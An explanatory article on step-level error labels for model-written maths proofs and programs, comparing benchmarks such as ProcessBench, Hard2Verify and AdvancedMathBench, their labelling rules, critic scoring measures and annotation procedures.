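# Step-level error labels for proofs and programs that have no final answer to check

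## What a step-level error label is and what a known final answer adds to it

A step-level error label marks where a piece of written reasoning, such as a solution to a maths problem, a proof or a program, first goes wrong. In current research, a language model has usually written the reasoning. Researchers use the labels to test critics (called verifiers in many papers), which are models asked to judge a piece of reasoning and say where it fails. A critic earns credit for locating the error that human experts found, and loses credit for missing it or objecting to sound work.

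### The first-error label

In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a critic receives a problem and a solution split into n steps, numbered 0 to n − 1. The critic must return the index of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is right. A label of 2 therefore means that the first error is in the third step.

One of their cases asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. In the model's solution, step 0 gives the period of cosine as 360°, and step 1 subtracts 360° to arrive correctly at cos 208°. Step 2 applies the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and turns 208° into −28°, so the label is 2. Step 3 uses the fact that cosine is an even function to get cos(−28°) = cos 28°. This is true, but it no longer helps with the problem, whose answer is 152.

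Step 3 is a carried-forward error, meaning that it is sound in itself but rests on an earlier wrong step. Two careful annotators could disagree about whether to call it wrong, which is why Zheng and colleagues stop at the first error. Researchers who label every step need a rule for such cases, and their rules conflict. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of mostly olympiad-style problems, counts any step derived from a mistake as wrong. *BioPRM* (2026), which deals with laboratory protocols, does not automatically count later steps as wrong because of an early error.

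Stopping at the first mistake also saves annotators effort. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) points out that when there is no easily checked answer, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake. Recording where that mistake occurs therefore adds almost no work. The drawback is that a second, unrelated mistake further down goes unrecorded, and a critic that reports only that second mistake gets no credit for it.

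### PRM800K and ProcessBench

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, collected the first large set of such labels, PRM800K. They wanted to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step of a solution, and compare it with an outcome reward model, which learns only from whether the final answer was right. Labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a technically valid but poor suggestion. The training set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. In the phase that produced about 95% of the labels, labellers stopped at the first negative step.

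That suited training better than testing. Zheng and colleagues counted only 90 complete solutions in the PRM800K test data in which a critic could look for an error, since the rest broke off at the mistake. ProcessBench has 3,400 complete solutions to problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the last two of which reach olympiad level. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, and one of them, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then re-divided all the solutions so that each step was a complete piece of reasoning. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics looked for the earliest error, which could be a mistake in calculation, logic or the use of a concept, or a missing justification. At least three annotators had to agree on each label.

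### What a known final answer contributes

Both teams worked on problems with known answers and relied heavily on those answers. Most basically, a known answer can show that a solution contains an error before anyone reads it. If every step is right, the answer is right, so a solution with a wrong answer must contain a wrong step. Lightman and colleagues used this to choose which solutions to have labelled. They picked wrong-answer solutions that their current PRM rated highly, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. Zheng and colleagues used the known answers to balance their sample, taking equal numbers of right-answer and wrong-answer solutions from each collection.

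The inference depends on the answer key being correct. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard exam questions, and judged 16 of the supplied answers incorrect or physically defective.

A known answer also makes it possible to label steps automatically. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, they cut the solution off after that step, had a model called the completer write N continuations, and compared each continuation's final answer with the known one. Their "hard" estimate counts a step as good if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, while their "soft" estimate is the fraction that do. If three of eight continuations succeed, the hard label is 1 and the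 soft label is 3/8. The team labelled about 440,000 solutions this way. On 160 GSM8K steps that they also labelled by hand, the hard estimate agreed with the human label 86% of the time at N = 4. Agreement fell as N grew further, because with enough attempts some continuation will reach the right answer even from a bad step.

That decline points to a weakness in the definition. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that sampling measures the chance of future success, whereas a label should record whether the present step is correct. The two can differ when a strong completer recovers from a wrong step or a weak one fails after a correct step. They trained one PRM on 860,000 samples with machine-made labels of this kind and another on 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K. On ProcessBench's combined measure,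 the PRM trained on sampled labels scored 40.1 out of 100 and the one trained on human labels scored 56.5. The sampled labels gave the better critic on grade-school problems (74.0 against 68.2) but a far worse one on the harder Omni-MATH problems (19.8 against 44.3).

Researchers have since used sampled labels for reasoning about code. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) checked 450 step labels by hand and confirmed 404, about 90%.

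Finally, annotators can check their own work against a known answer. Lightman and colleagues showed their labellers the correct final answer, which sometimes helped them clear up their own misunderstandings, but withheld worked solutions to avoid biasing them towards one method. Zheng and colleagues added reference solutions because even doctoral-level annotators hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem. They also discarded every case in which the final answer was wrong but the annotators had found no error. These made up fewer than 1% of cases, and most were at olympiad level. This check can reveal that annotators missed an error when the final answer is wrong, but not when it is right.

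### Right answers reached by wrong steps

How much this matters depends on how often a model reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) excludes this case by defining any solution with an incorrect step as having an incorrect final answer. The ProcessBench labels contradict that assumption, more strongly on harder problems.

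| Problem collection | Solutions with a right answer | Of these, with a wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

A right answer is therefore good evidence of right reasoning on grade-school problems, but on the hardest collection, a solution with a right answer is about as likely to have faulty reasoning as not. This also helps explain why sampled labels do badly there, since many of the continuations that reach the right answer contain faulty reasoning.

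The models behind these figures date from 2024, and stronger models make fewer such errors. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 physics solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with a right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a reasoning error. The argument for the answer itself failed in only two of the 24. One of those two questions asked, in part, whether fitting a mute to a violin's bridge moves a certain resonance frequency up or down. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that an amplitude falls, which is a different quantity. Most of the other errors were in side remarks, in attempts that the model abandoned or repaired, or in arithmetic too minor to change the result. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because Zheng and colleagues count a missing but necessary justification as an error, while Yeadon and colleagues do not count a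 plausible claim as false just because it lacks support.

How often a correct answer comes with an incorrect proof also varies a good deal between models of the same generation. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had human judges grade full solutions to competition problems with known answers. When a correct answer counted only if its proof was also correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

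The same limit applies to critics. Yeadon and colleagues gave eight critics the correct answer to each question and warned them that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning. The share of errors caught rose by 30 percentage points on solutions with wrong answers, but fell by 8 points, a change within the margin of error, on solutions with right answers and a hidden error. A rule that flags every solution whose answer differs from the correct one would have beaten every critic that worked without the correct answer, but it would have caught none of the hidden errors. Even a full reference solution does not fully solve the problem, at least for older models. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025), supplying one raised GPT-4o's accuracy in finding the first error on PRM800K problems from 39.3% to only 43.7%.

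### When the task is "prove that" or "write a program that"

In a proof problem, the conclusion is part of the question. Every attempt ends with the statement it was supposed to establish, so the last line doesn't show whether the steps above it are correct, and none of the help described so far is available. There is no wrong answer to show that an error exists, or to alert an annotator who has overlooked one. The completer can still write continuations, but there is nothing to compare them with. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that sampling removes the need for a human to label each step but still depends on the final target. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats rewards for final answers as inapplicable to theorem proving, and starts from proofs scored by mathematical experts.

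A program has no single correct text to match, since two working programs may share hardly a line, but it can be run and tested. If it fails a sound test, it contains an error somewhere, just as a maths solution does if its final answer is wrong. If it passes, it may still fail on an input that nobody tried. Tests therefore partly replace the answer key, to a degree that depends on who wrote them and how thoroughly.

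*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) recommended feedback on outcomes where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and feedback on the process elsewhere. Proofs have no such measure, so the label depends on the judgement of whoever read the proof.

### Measuring a critic

A critic can go wrong by rejecting sound work or by passing flawed work, and a useful score has to register both. The acceptance rate is the share of valid proofs, those labelled as having no error that counts, that the critic accepts. The detection rate is the share of flawed proofs that it catches. If the task asks for the location, a critic that raises the alarm at the wrong step has not caught the error. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the two rates:

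balanced F1 = 2 × acceptance × detection / (acceptance + detection)

Suppose a benchmark has 100 proofs, 80 valid and 20 flawed, and asks only for a verdict on each.

| Critic | Acceptance rate | Detection rate | Plain accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 (100%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 80% | 0% |
| Rejects everything | 0 of 80 (0%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 20% | 0% |
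| Reads the proofs, with some mistakes | 60 of 80 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 75% | 75% |

The critic that accepts everything ranks first on plain accuracy, at 80%, because 80% of the set is correct. The harmonic mean is zero whenever either rate is zero, so accepting everything and rejecting everything both score zero. If critics also had to identify the wrong step, and the third critic did so in 9 of its 15 catches, its detection rate would drop to 45% and its balanced F1 to about 56%.

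Real critics come close to both extremes. On the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct accepted 98.3% of the correct solutions and located 0.9% of the errors, which gave it a balanced F1 of 1.8%. In the physics study, DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 94.5% of all solutions. It therefore caught 97.2% of the flawed ones, more than any other critic tested, but accepted only 7.8% of the sound ones.

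The names of these measures often cause confusion. In most of machine learning, F1 combines precision and recall, and its value changes with the proportion of flawed items in the set. The "F1" reported for ProcessBench is the balanced version above. Papers also differ on which class they call positive. Pandit and colleagues call a correct step or solution positive, so their true positive rate is the share of correct work that is accepted. Yeadon and colleagues and *BioPRM* call an error positive, so their true positive rate is the share of errors that are detected. A "false positive" can therefore mean either a flawed proof that was accepted or a sound proof that was rejected, depending on the paper.

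## Deciding what counts as an error in a proof

Labeling a proof requires first deciding which defects count as errors. A mathematician reading a colleague's draft will usually ignore a misprint, fill in a missing routine detail and object only if the argument cannot be fixed. An olympiad marker may deduct points for omitting the same detail. Two careful readers can therefore agree about the mathematics and still label the proof differently.

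### One proof with four defensible labels

Suppose a model has to prove that 6 divides n³ − n for every integer n, and writes the following:

- Step 0: n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 2).
- Step 1: Since n − 1, n and n + 1 are three consecutive integers, their product is divisible by 2 and by 3.
- Step 2: A number divisible by two integers is divisible by their product, so this product is divisible by 6.
- Step 3: Therefore 6 divides n³ − n.

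The theorem is true and the strategy is the usual one, but three of the four steps are flawed. Step 0 is false because at n = 2 the left side is 6 and the right side is 8. The author evidently meant n + 1, which is what step 1 uses. Step 1 is true but omits the reason, which is that one of any two consecutive integers is even and one of any three is a multiple of 3. Step 2 relies on a false general statement, since 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6 but not by 24. The statement holds for two integers with no common factor, such as 2 and 3, so the conclusion about 6 is correct.

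| Rule | Step 0 (slip) | Step 1 (no reason given) | Step 2 (missing condition) | First-error label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any false statement or missing reason is an error | Error | Error | Error | 0 |
| Obvious slips pass, but every claim needs a reason | Passes | Error | Error | 1 |
| Obvious slips and well-known facts pass, but false general statements do not | Passes | Passes | Error | 2 |
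| Anything that a small correction would repair passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | −1 |

All of these rules are reasonable. The second would suit a first course in number theory, where the fact in step 1 is most of what the exercise tests, though mathematicians would use that fact in a research paper without explaining it. But the choice of rule determines which critics score well. A critic that noticed all three defects, dismissed the first two as harmless and returned 2 would get no credit if the label were 0, 1 or −1.

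### Slips, gaps and misused theorems

A gap is a claim that may be true but that the text does not justify. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, but they count incorrect calculations and algebraic manipulations as errors without that condition. Under a literal reading of their definition, the example's label is 0. But they also encouraged annotators to rely on their own expertise, and an annotator who took n + 2 for a misprint would probably move on to step 2, because the gap in step 1 does not affect the solution's validity.

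Pandit and colleagues set a stricter standard, modelled on competitions where a solution must be correct throughout to earn full points. A step is wrong if it makes an unfounded logical leap or relies on an earlier claim that the proof has not sufficiently justified. In their guide, they ask annotators to document every error, "no matter how minor", so step 0 is wrong whatever the author meant. Step 1 is less clear even under this standard, because they allow a proof to use known results and an annotator could accept it as one.

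When a proof does invoke a known theorem, the annotators must check both that the situation meets all the theorem's assumptions and that the proof states and applies the theorem's consequence correctly. Step 2 passes the first check, because 2 and 3 have no common factor, but fails the second, because the theorem as stated is false. Other guides use different criteria. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts a theorem as misapplied if the proof violates its conditions or does not verify them. A proof that uses a theorem correctly but never mentions its conditions could therefore pass under the first guide and fail under *AdvancedMathBench*.

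Some gaps are real mistakes. In one Hard2Verify solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about an equation but proved it for only one input. It then treated the two sides as identical polynomials with matching coefficients. The annotators objected that equality at one point does not make the coefficients match. Seed-OSS-36B, the critic that Pandit and colleagues examined, accepted the step without mentioning the generalisation. A rule that accepted every plausible claim would also have missed this error.

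### Fatal and recoverable errors

Kong and colleagues work with proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level. They reject labels that record only the first error because model-written proofs often contain minor slips before the failure that matters.

They therefore ask for two kinds of label. A fatal error invalidates the chain of reasoning or prevents the proof from reaching its conclusion. Their examples include proving only one direction of an equivalence and treating a necessary condition as sufficient. A recoverable error, such as a notation slip, a small algebraic mistake or a short omitted argument, can be fixed with a minor correction or a little extra justification, without changing the strategy. Annotators record the first fatal error, all recoverable errors before it, and a written comment explaining the verdict. They don't have to record later errors, because the proof has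 already failed.

One of their cases concerns the theorem that, among smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. The model used the calculus of variations, which finds curves whose length does not change to first order under small deformations that preserve the area. It showed that any such curve has constant curvature and must be a circle, and concluded in step 9 that the circle is the shortest. But this argument only shows that if a shortest curve exists, it is a circle. The model also needed to prove that one exists, so the annotators marked step 9 as the first fatal error. They marked an earlier error, in step 5, as recoverable. The model had defined the normal vector as pointing to the right of the curve but used a formula for one pointing to the left. A strict first-error label would be 5, which would direct the critic to the sign convention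 instead of the missing existence proof.

The boundary between recoverable and fatal errors is not always sharp. In the n³ − n example, steps 0 and 1 are clearly recoverable. Step 2 is too, if the test is whether a few words would repair it, because adding "with no common factor" is enough. But the team also lists an invalid application of a theorem as an example of a fatal error, so an annotator could reasonably label step 2 fatal. Under the protocol, cases the annotator is unsure about go to further discussion.

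Kong and colleagues count a proof as correct overall only if it has neither a fatal nor a recoverable error, so a proof whose only defect is a notation slip is classed with one that proves nothing. This affects how well critics appear to perform. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted 112 proofs that the experts had marked as containing an error. In 11 of them, the defect it missed was a citation of the wrong step or lemma, and many mathematicians would also have accepted those proofs because the underlying mathematics was otherwise correct.

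Still, the two-part label keeps information that a single index loses. It lets people build a strict benchmark from the earliest error of either kind or a lenient one from only the fatal errors. For the perimeter proof, the strict choice gives 5 and the lenient choice gives 9, which nobody could recover from a label that records only 5.

### Missing cases and "similarly"

An omission is hard to label because the error is missing text. Pandit and colleagues resolve this by convention. If the proof as a whole leaves out a case, annotators mark the last step, where the author claims to have finished. If the proof of an intermediate result leaves something out, they mark the step with that result and any later step that depends on it. In their example, a proof about all real numbers treats positive and negative numbers separately but considers only whole numbers in the positive case. Annotators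 would mark the step with the conclusion for positive numbers.

Sometimes the label has a more natural place. In a solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote every number α that is not an even integer as m + β, with m odd and β between 2/3 and 1. The annotators pointed out that this leaves out the case in which m is even and β lies between 0 and 1/3. The faulty division into cases is a written step, so a critic can point to it.

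Marking the last step of an unfinished proof can produce odd-looking labels. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) takes its step labels from Lean, a language for formal proofs in which a computer checks every step. It also marks an unfinished argument at its final step. In one example, the model had to show that a sum of quadratic functions is zero at two different points. It derived an inequality, wrote "Let S denote the sum of all the aᵢ" as step 19, and stopped. Step 19 is labelled as an error, although naming a sum is not wrong. The team tested four commercial models, and all four accepted all 19 steps. They should have detected that the proof was unfinished, but the prompt did not specify which step to mark in that case.

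Under first-error scoring, the convention for placing error labels can determine whether a critic is marked correct. Suppose a proof leaves out a case in step 3 and draws its final conclusion in step 9. A critic that identifies the missing case and returns 3 will be scored as having missed the error if the annotators' convention puts the label at 9.

Authors also omit arguments by writing that one case follows "similarly" from another. This is often valid, but it is also a common source of errors. For example, dividing both sides of an inequality by x preserves its direction if x is positive. It would be a mistake to then say that the negative case is similar, because dividing by a negative number reverses the direction. Pandit and colleagues allow such phrases, but annotators must confirm that the new case meets the assumptions of the old one and that the same reasoning applies, which in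 effect means writing the omitted argument themselves.

### Steps after the first error

Researchers who label every step also need a rule for steps that rely on an earlier error. Pandit and colleagues mark all such steps as wrong, so the 780 wrong steps in Hard2Verify are not 780 separate mistakes.

Under this rule, the annotator must work out which steps depend on which. In the n³ − n proof, step 3 uses the factorisation from step 0, so it is wrong if step 0 is wrong. Step 1 is a statement about three consecutive integers and would be true without step 0. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues mark every step after the first failure as incorrect, whether or not it depends on the failed step. Their labels are simpler to produce because the annotator does not have to trace dependencies, but they give less information about each later step.

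PRMBench, another benchmark for step-level critics, uses a third convention, marking only the steps that introduce errors. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues told the critics they tested on it to reject every step after the first error. PRMBench's standard score would have penalised this, so they measured only whether the critics found the first error. The first-error label is the same under all of these conventions, because a carried-forward error always comes after its source.

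Steps are harder to label when a proof includes corrections to its own earlier steps. Models that reason at length often make a mistake and then try to fix it or start again. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes two rules for such text. Under the first, error propagation, a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier error without correcting it or starting a new approach. Under the second, error cessation, a step is right if it corrects the earlier error or starts a new, error-free approach. Suppose the n³ − n proof had included, after step 1, the correction "the last factor in step 0 should be n + 1". Step 0 would still be wrong, but the correction would be right, and later steps could rely on it.

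A first-error label can't record that an author later withdrew a wrong formula. If the formula is in step 0, the label is still 0, as if the author had never noticed the slip. A reader who asks whether the final text proves the theorem would ignore the withdrawn formula. Either reading is reasonable, but the labeling guide has to specify one.

Yang and colleagues also tested three existing process reward models on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. Every step was correct in one set, while the solutions in the other contained errors that their authors later corrected. The team measured how often each model classified the solutions as correct.

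| Process reward model | Every step correct | Errors later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

The team concludes that such models are less effective on reasoning that corrects itself. That is probably part of the explanation, but the scoring rule matters too. Under a first-error rule, every solution in the right-hand column contains a wrong step, so a model that rejects it is following the rule.

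Labelling steps beyond the first error also yields more training data from the same solutions, though the benefit in this study was small. The team trained one model on all the step labels and another on the same solutions cut off at the first error, then used each to choose among 64 attempts at each problem. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the chosen attempt was correct 79.2% of the time with the full labels and 78.0% with the truncated ones. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the results differed by one problem.

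### Strict and lenient rules

The written rules of the four data sets differ on most of these points.

| Authors | Data set | Claim without a reason | Steps after an error | What the label records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandit and colleagues | Hard2Verify | Wrong if not sufficiently justified | Wrong if they depend on it | A verdict on every step |
| Zheng and colleagues | ProcessBench | Wrong if it affects validity | Not labelled | The first wrong step |
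| Kong and colleagues | AdvancedMathBench | Fatal if essential, recoverable if small | Not labelled after a fatal error | The first fatal error and earlier recoverable ones |
| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | LeanPRM | Wrong | All wrong | A verdict on every step |

A strict rule is much easier to apply, because an annotator can mark a claim as inadequately justified without knowing whether it is true. A lenient rule requires the annotator to judge whether a gap in the justification matters, which usually means knowing how to fill it. On a hard proof, that may be the most difficult part of the annotation.

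There is no obvious limit to how strict a labeler should be, because every proof in ordinary language leaves out routine steps, and someone has to decide which ones are routine. A strict label can also reflect how fully the author explained the argument, when the benchmark's user wanted to know whether the theorem had been proved.

Differences between rules can also distort comparisons between critics. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained two copies of the same 4-billion-parameter model by the same method, one on their own labels and one on the human labels of PRM800K. The model trained on their own labels did better on Hard2Verify, where its acceptance and detection rates averaged 72.8%, against 63.1% for the other. On ProcessBench, the model trained on human labels did better, with a balanced F1 of 83.0 against 74.9.

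The team suspects that most of the ProcessBench deficit comes from the labelling rules. Their labels mark the first unjustified step, whereas ProcessBench doesn't count a missing justification as an error if it does no harm. If someone corrected the slip in step 0 of the n³ − n proof, a critic trained on the team's rule might return 1 where ProcessBench's rule gives 2, and it would be marked wrong for flagging a step too early. The team counted these early flags at three stages of a longer training run and found 158, then 236, then 379. The trend fits their explanation, but the training data also changed during the run, and nobody has checked whether the steps flagged early had real gaps. The team also mentions a competing explanation, that the short solutions in ProcessBench resemble those in PRM800K.

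Critics also need to be told which rule applies. Pandit and colleagues asked annotators to reject unjustified leaps, but their prompt for critics mentions only mathematical errors, logical inconsistencies and carried-forward errors. Critics may therefore have accepted some of the gaps on Hard2Verify because they were never given the rule against them. Kong and colleagues told critics to accept a claim only if the proof adequately justifies it, and to judge conservatively when a step is plausible but under-justified. Under that instruction, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 proofs in which the experts had found no error of any kind. The team attributed 94 of those rejections to excessive strictness, such as objecting to a conventional omission or an equivalent formulation.

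Excess rigour also appears in research mathematics. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested a critic on 21 AI-written proofs from First Proof, a challenge made up of research-level problems. Experts had judged 10 of the proofs flawed and 11 valid, allowing for minor omissions that an author could fix. The critic tried to write out each step in full, listing what it took from the proof, what it took from the literature and what it treated as routine. When it found an apparent flaw, it had to reconsider whether the flaw was mathematical or only a matter of wording. It rejected all 10 flawed proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones.

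Sun traces the three wrong rejections to conventions that specialists do not state. One proof concerned a subgroup of a real semisimple Lie group, a type of continuous symmetry group. Researchers in that area take such groups to be linear, meaning that their elements can be written as matrices, though the general definition does not require it. The critic did not assume this and could not complete the argument. The other two proofs answered one question about positive semidefinite kernels, which are functions that measure similarity between data points. Specialists expect the diagonal entries of the corresponding matrix to be positive, but the definition allows zeros, and the proofs used an inversion that fails if there are any.

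The critic may not have been wrong, because its objections were correct under a rule that requires every assumption to appear in the text. By that rule, the experts' labels were lenient. The evidence is also thin, consisting of three rejections on two problems and the author's own diagnosis of them. The extra rigour did not raise the total score either. The same underlying model, when asked only to check the proofs sentence by sentence, also got 18 of 21 right. It wrongly rejected two valid proofs and missed one flawed one, so the more elaborate method caught one more flawed proof but wrongly rejected one more valid one.

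The larger AdvancedMathBench sample makes the general pattern more credible. In the Lie group case, after Sun gave the critic the reference solution and the problem's initial conditions, it accepted the proof it had rejected. This suggests that benchmark authors could write the field's conventions into each problem statement, so that critics and annotators start from the same assumptions.

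## Annotating olympiad proofs and what it costs

Pandit and colleagues published their procedure, labeling guide and timings for Hard2Verify, in which experts labeled each step of model-written olympiad proofs as right or wrong. The team started with 80 problems and finished with 200 proofs, which contain 1,860 steps. The work took more than 500 hours.

### Choosing problems

The team took problems that ten competitions had set or published since 2024. Almost half came from the 2023 and 2024 shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The organisers pick each year's six problems from these shortlists, which usually become public a year later. Twelve problems came from the Putnam competition for undergraduates in the US and Canada, and the rest from the 2025 IMO and other contests of that year. The team left out problems that depend on an image. Olympiad problems are convenient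 for this work because annotators can consult the official solutions.

The problems had to be recent because a model's training data may include older ones with their solutions. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of this in 435 model-written proofs, which experts graded from 0 to 7, by comparing scores on problems from before and after each model's training cutoff. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 2.73 on the older problems and 1.72 on the newer ones. The averages for o3 and DeepSeek-R1 each fell by about 0.4. Some of this may reflect changes in difficulty, since o3 did better on the 2025 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad than on earlier years' contests.

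If a model has memorised the official solution, its proof is weak evidence of the errors it makes when it has to find an argument itself. Memorisation matters less for the critic, because the proof it judges is new even if the problem is old. Dekoninck and colleagues tested the worst case by giving eight critics the official solution along with the proof. The critics' accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

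The advantage of using recent problems also fades over time. Even the newest problems in Hard2Verify had been public for about a year when Pandit and colleagues published it at a conference in July 2026.

### Generating proofs and splitting them into steps

Pandit and colleagues gave each problem once to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, without web search or code. They wanted strong models because weak ones make errors that are too easy to find. The study by Ma and colleagues supports this. On 36 problems, 70% and 72% of the proofs written by two small models earned no marks. The team's automatic grader was off by an average of 0.43 marks on the small models' proofs and 0.93 on the main set.

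Each model was prompted to mark the beginning and end of every step as it wrote. This is simpler than dividing a finished proof, but the precision of the labels then depends on how the model divides its work. If a model puts four claims into one step and the third is false, the label covers all four, so a critic that objects to a different claim in that step still gets credit.

Pandit and colleagues therefore discarded responses made up of a few long, dense steps, along with some degenerate outputs. This left 200 of the 240 responses, with an average of 9.3 steps each. The filter removed 8 of Claude Sonnet 4's 80 responses but 32 of the 160 from the other two models, which were the stronger provers. So Hard2Verify contains few very compressed proofs, although those may be the hardest to check.

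### Recruiting annotators and testing the guide

The 52 annotators came through Turing, a company that supplies expert-made data for AI. Thirty-five had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field.

Other teams looked for competition experience instead. Dekoninck and colleagues, who wanted a single verdict on each proof, personally recruited 13 judges who had competed in the IMO or reached the last stage of their country's selection for it. They gave undergraduate-level problems only to judges qualified for them. Ma and colleagues used five experts with Putnam-level or national olympiad experience.

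A large pool of annotators can finish sooner, but each one gets less practice. Hard2Verify's annotators averaged about 10 hours each. Dekoninck and colleagues' judges averaged about 390 proofs each, which gave them far more time to settle on a common standard. Consistency in a pool like Hard2Verify's depends much more on the written guide and the reviewers.

All three teams ran a pilot to find out where the guide was unclear. Pandit and colleagues annotated three responses themselves, went through samples with the annotators over several rounds, and revised the instructions. Ma and colleagues had two experts mark the same 108 proofs independently, discuss their disagreements, and pass on what they learned to the others. Dekoninck and colleagues ran the largest pilot, in which four judges graded about 300 proofs, about 35% of them twice. A pilot of three responses can expose a confusing instruction,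 but it is unlikely to include many of the borderline cases on which annotators will later disagree, such as a theorem cited without its conditions.

### Labelling and reviewing

For each response, the annotator had the problem, the official solution and the numbered steps. The guide describes the official solution as only one valid approach, so an annotator could not reject a proof for taking another route. When a proof did so, the official solution was of limited help, and the annotator had to follow the new argument using only permitted aids such as web search, mathematical software and language models. The first labelling of a response took 90 minutes on average and up to four hours.

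Other people then reviewed the labels in three rounds, checking them against the mathematics and the guide and resolving disagreements. The work arrived in batches, and Pandit and colleagues spot-checked each batch. In the end, 1,080 steps were labelled correct and 780 incorrect.

### Selecting proofs that a model judges inconsistently

Pandit and colleagues kept almost everything their models wrote. Kong and colleagues, who built AdvancedMathBench, used a model to select the proofs that experts would review.

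Their problems come from undergraduate course exams, doctoral qualifying exams, a Chinese student contest and textbooks. Several leading models wrote proofs for each problem. A smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, then judged every proof several times, and the team measured how far its verdicts varied using their entropy:

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of runs in which the model judges the proof valid. With eight runs, the entropy is 0 if all agree, 0.54 if they split seven to one, and 1, the maximum, if they split evenly. The team dropped problems whose proofs the model consistently accepted, because they were probably easy, and dropped individual proofs on which its verdict did not vary. Experts with doctoral-level training checked the rest, corrected problem statements and reference solutions, and discarded malformed proofs, which left 888 proofs.

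The experts then examined each proof in full and labelled its fatal and recoverable errors. They could also flag cases that nobody could judge, such as a proof attached to the wrong problem.

This selection removes obvious successes and failures, so experts spend their time on proofs that are hard for at least one model. But it also removes proofs that the model consistently misjudges. If Intern-S2-Preview-35B misses a subtle error in all eight runs, the entropy is 0, the same as for a simple, correct proof. The procedure therefore cannot distinguish the errors that a benchmark for critics needs most from easy cases.

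The screening also changes what the scores mean. A detection rate of 60% on proofs that get split verdicts from a model does not imply a rate of 60% on everything that models write. The screening model might also be at a disadvantage, because the team removed the cases it was sure about, including those it got right. The results show little sign of this, though. When only the verdict is counted, gpt-oss-120b, which comes from a different developer, had exactly the same acceptance and detection rates as Intern-S2-Preview-35B.

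Selecting proofs by disagreement can also skew the sample towards flawed ones, as Kong and colleagues report from labelling further proofs this way to train a critic. Adding these proofs to the training data raised the critic's detection rate from 72.1% to 79.8% but lowered its acceptance rate from 66.1% to 56.8%, because it had become biased towards finding errors. To correct this, they had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs that two strong models had approved. The acceptance rate rose to 81.4%, while the detection rate fell to 77.0%. These figures come from only 94 test proofs, and only models had checked that the repaired proofs were valid.

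The 888 benchmark proofs seem fairly balanced between valid and flawed. GPT-5.5 detected 73.3% of the flawed proofs and wrongly accepted the other 112, which implies about 420 flawed proofs in total. The same calculation for Intern-S2-Preview-35B gives about 410. That would leave roughly 470 valid proofs, many more than in Hard2Verify.

### Marking errors in the text itself

For *REFGRADER* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one solution to each of 90 challenging problems chosen from the IMO shortlists of 2017 to 2023. Evaluators marked each faulty passage directly in the text, without numbered steps, and gave it an error type. One type is proof by example, which the paper illustrates with a claim that a statement is "highly probable" because it holds for n = 1, 2 and 3. Other types include circular reasoning, invented facts and calculation mistakes. A general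 type, wrong logical conclusion, covers errors that fit nowhere else.

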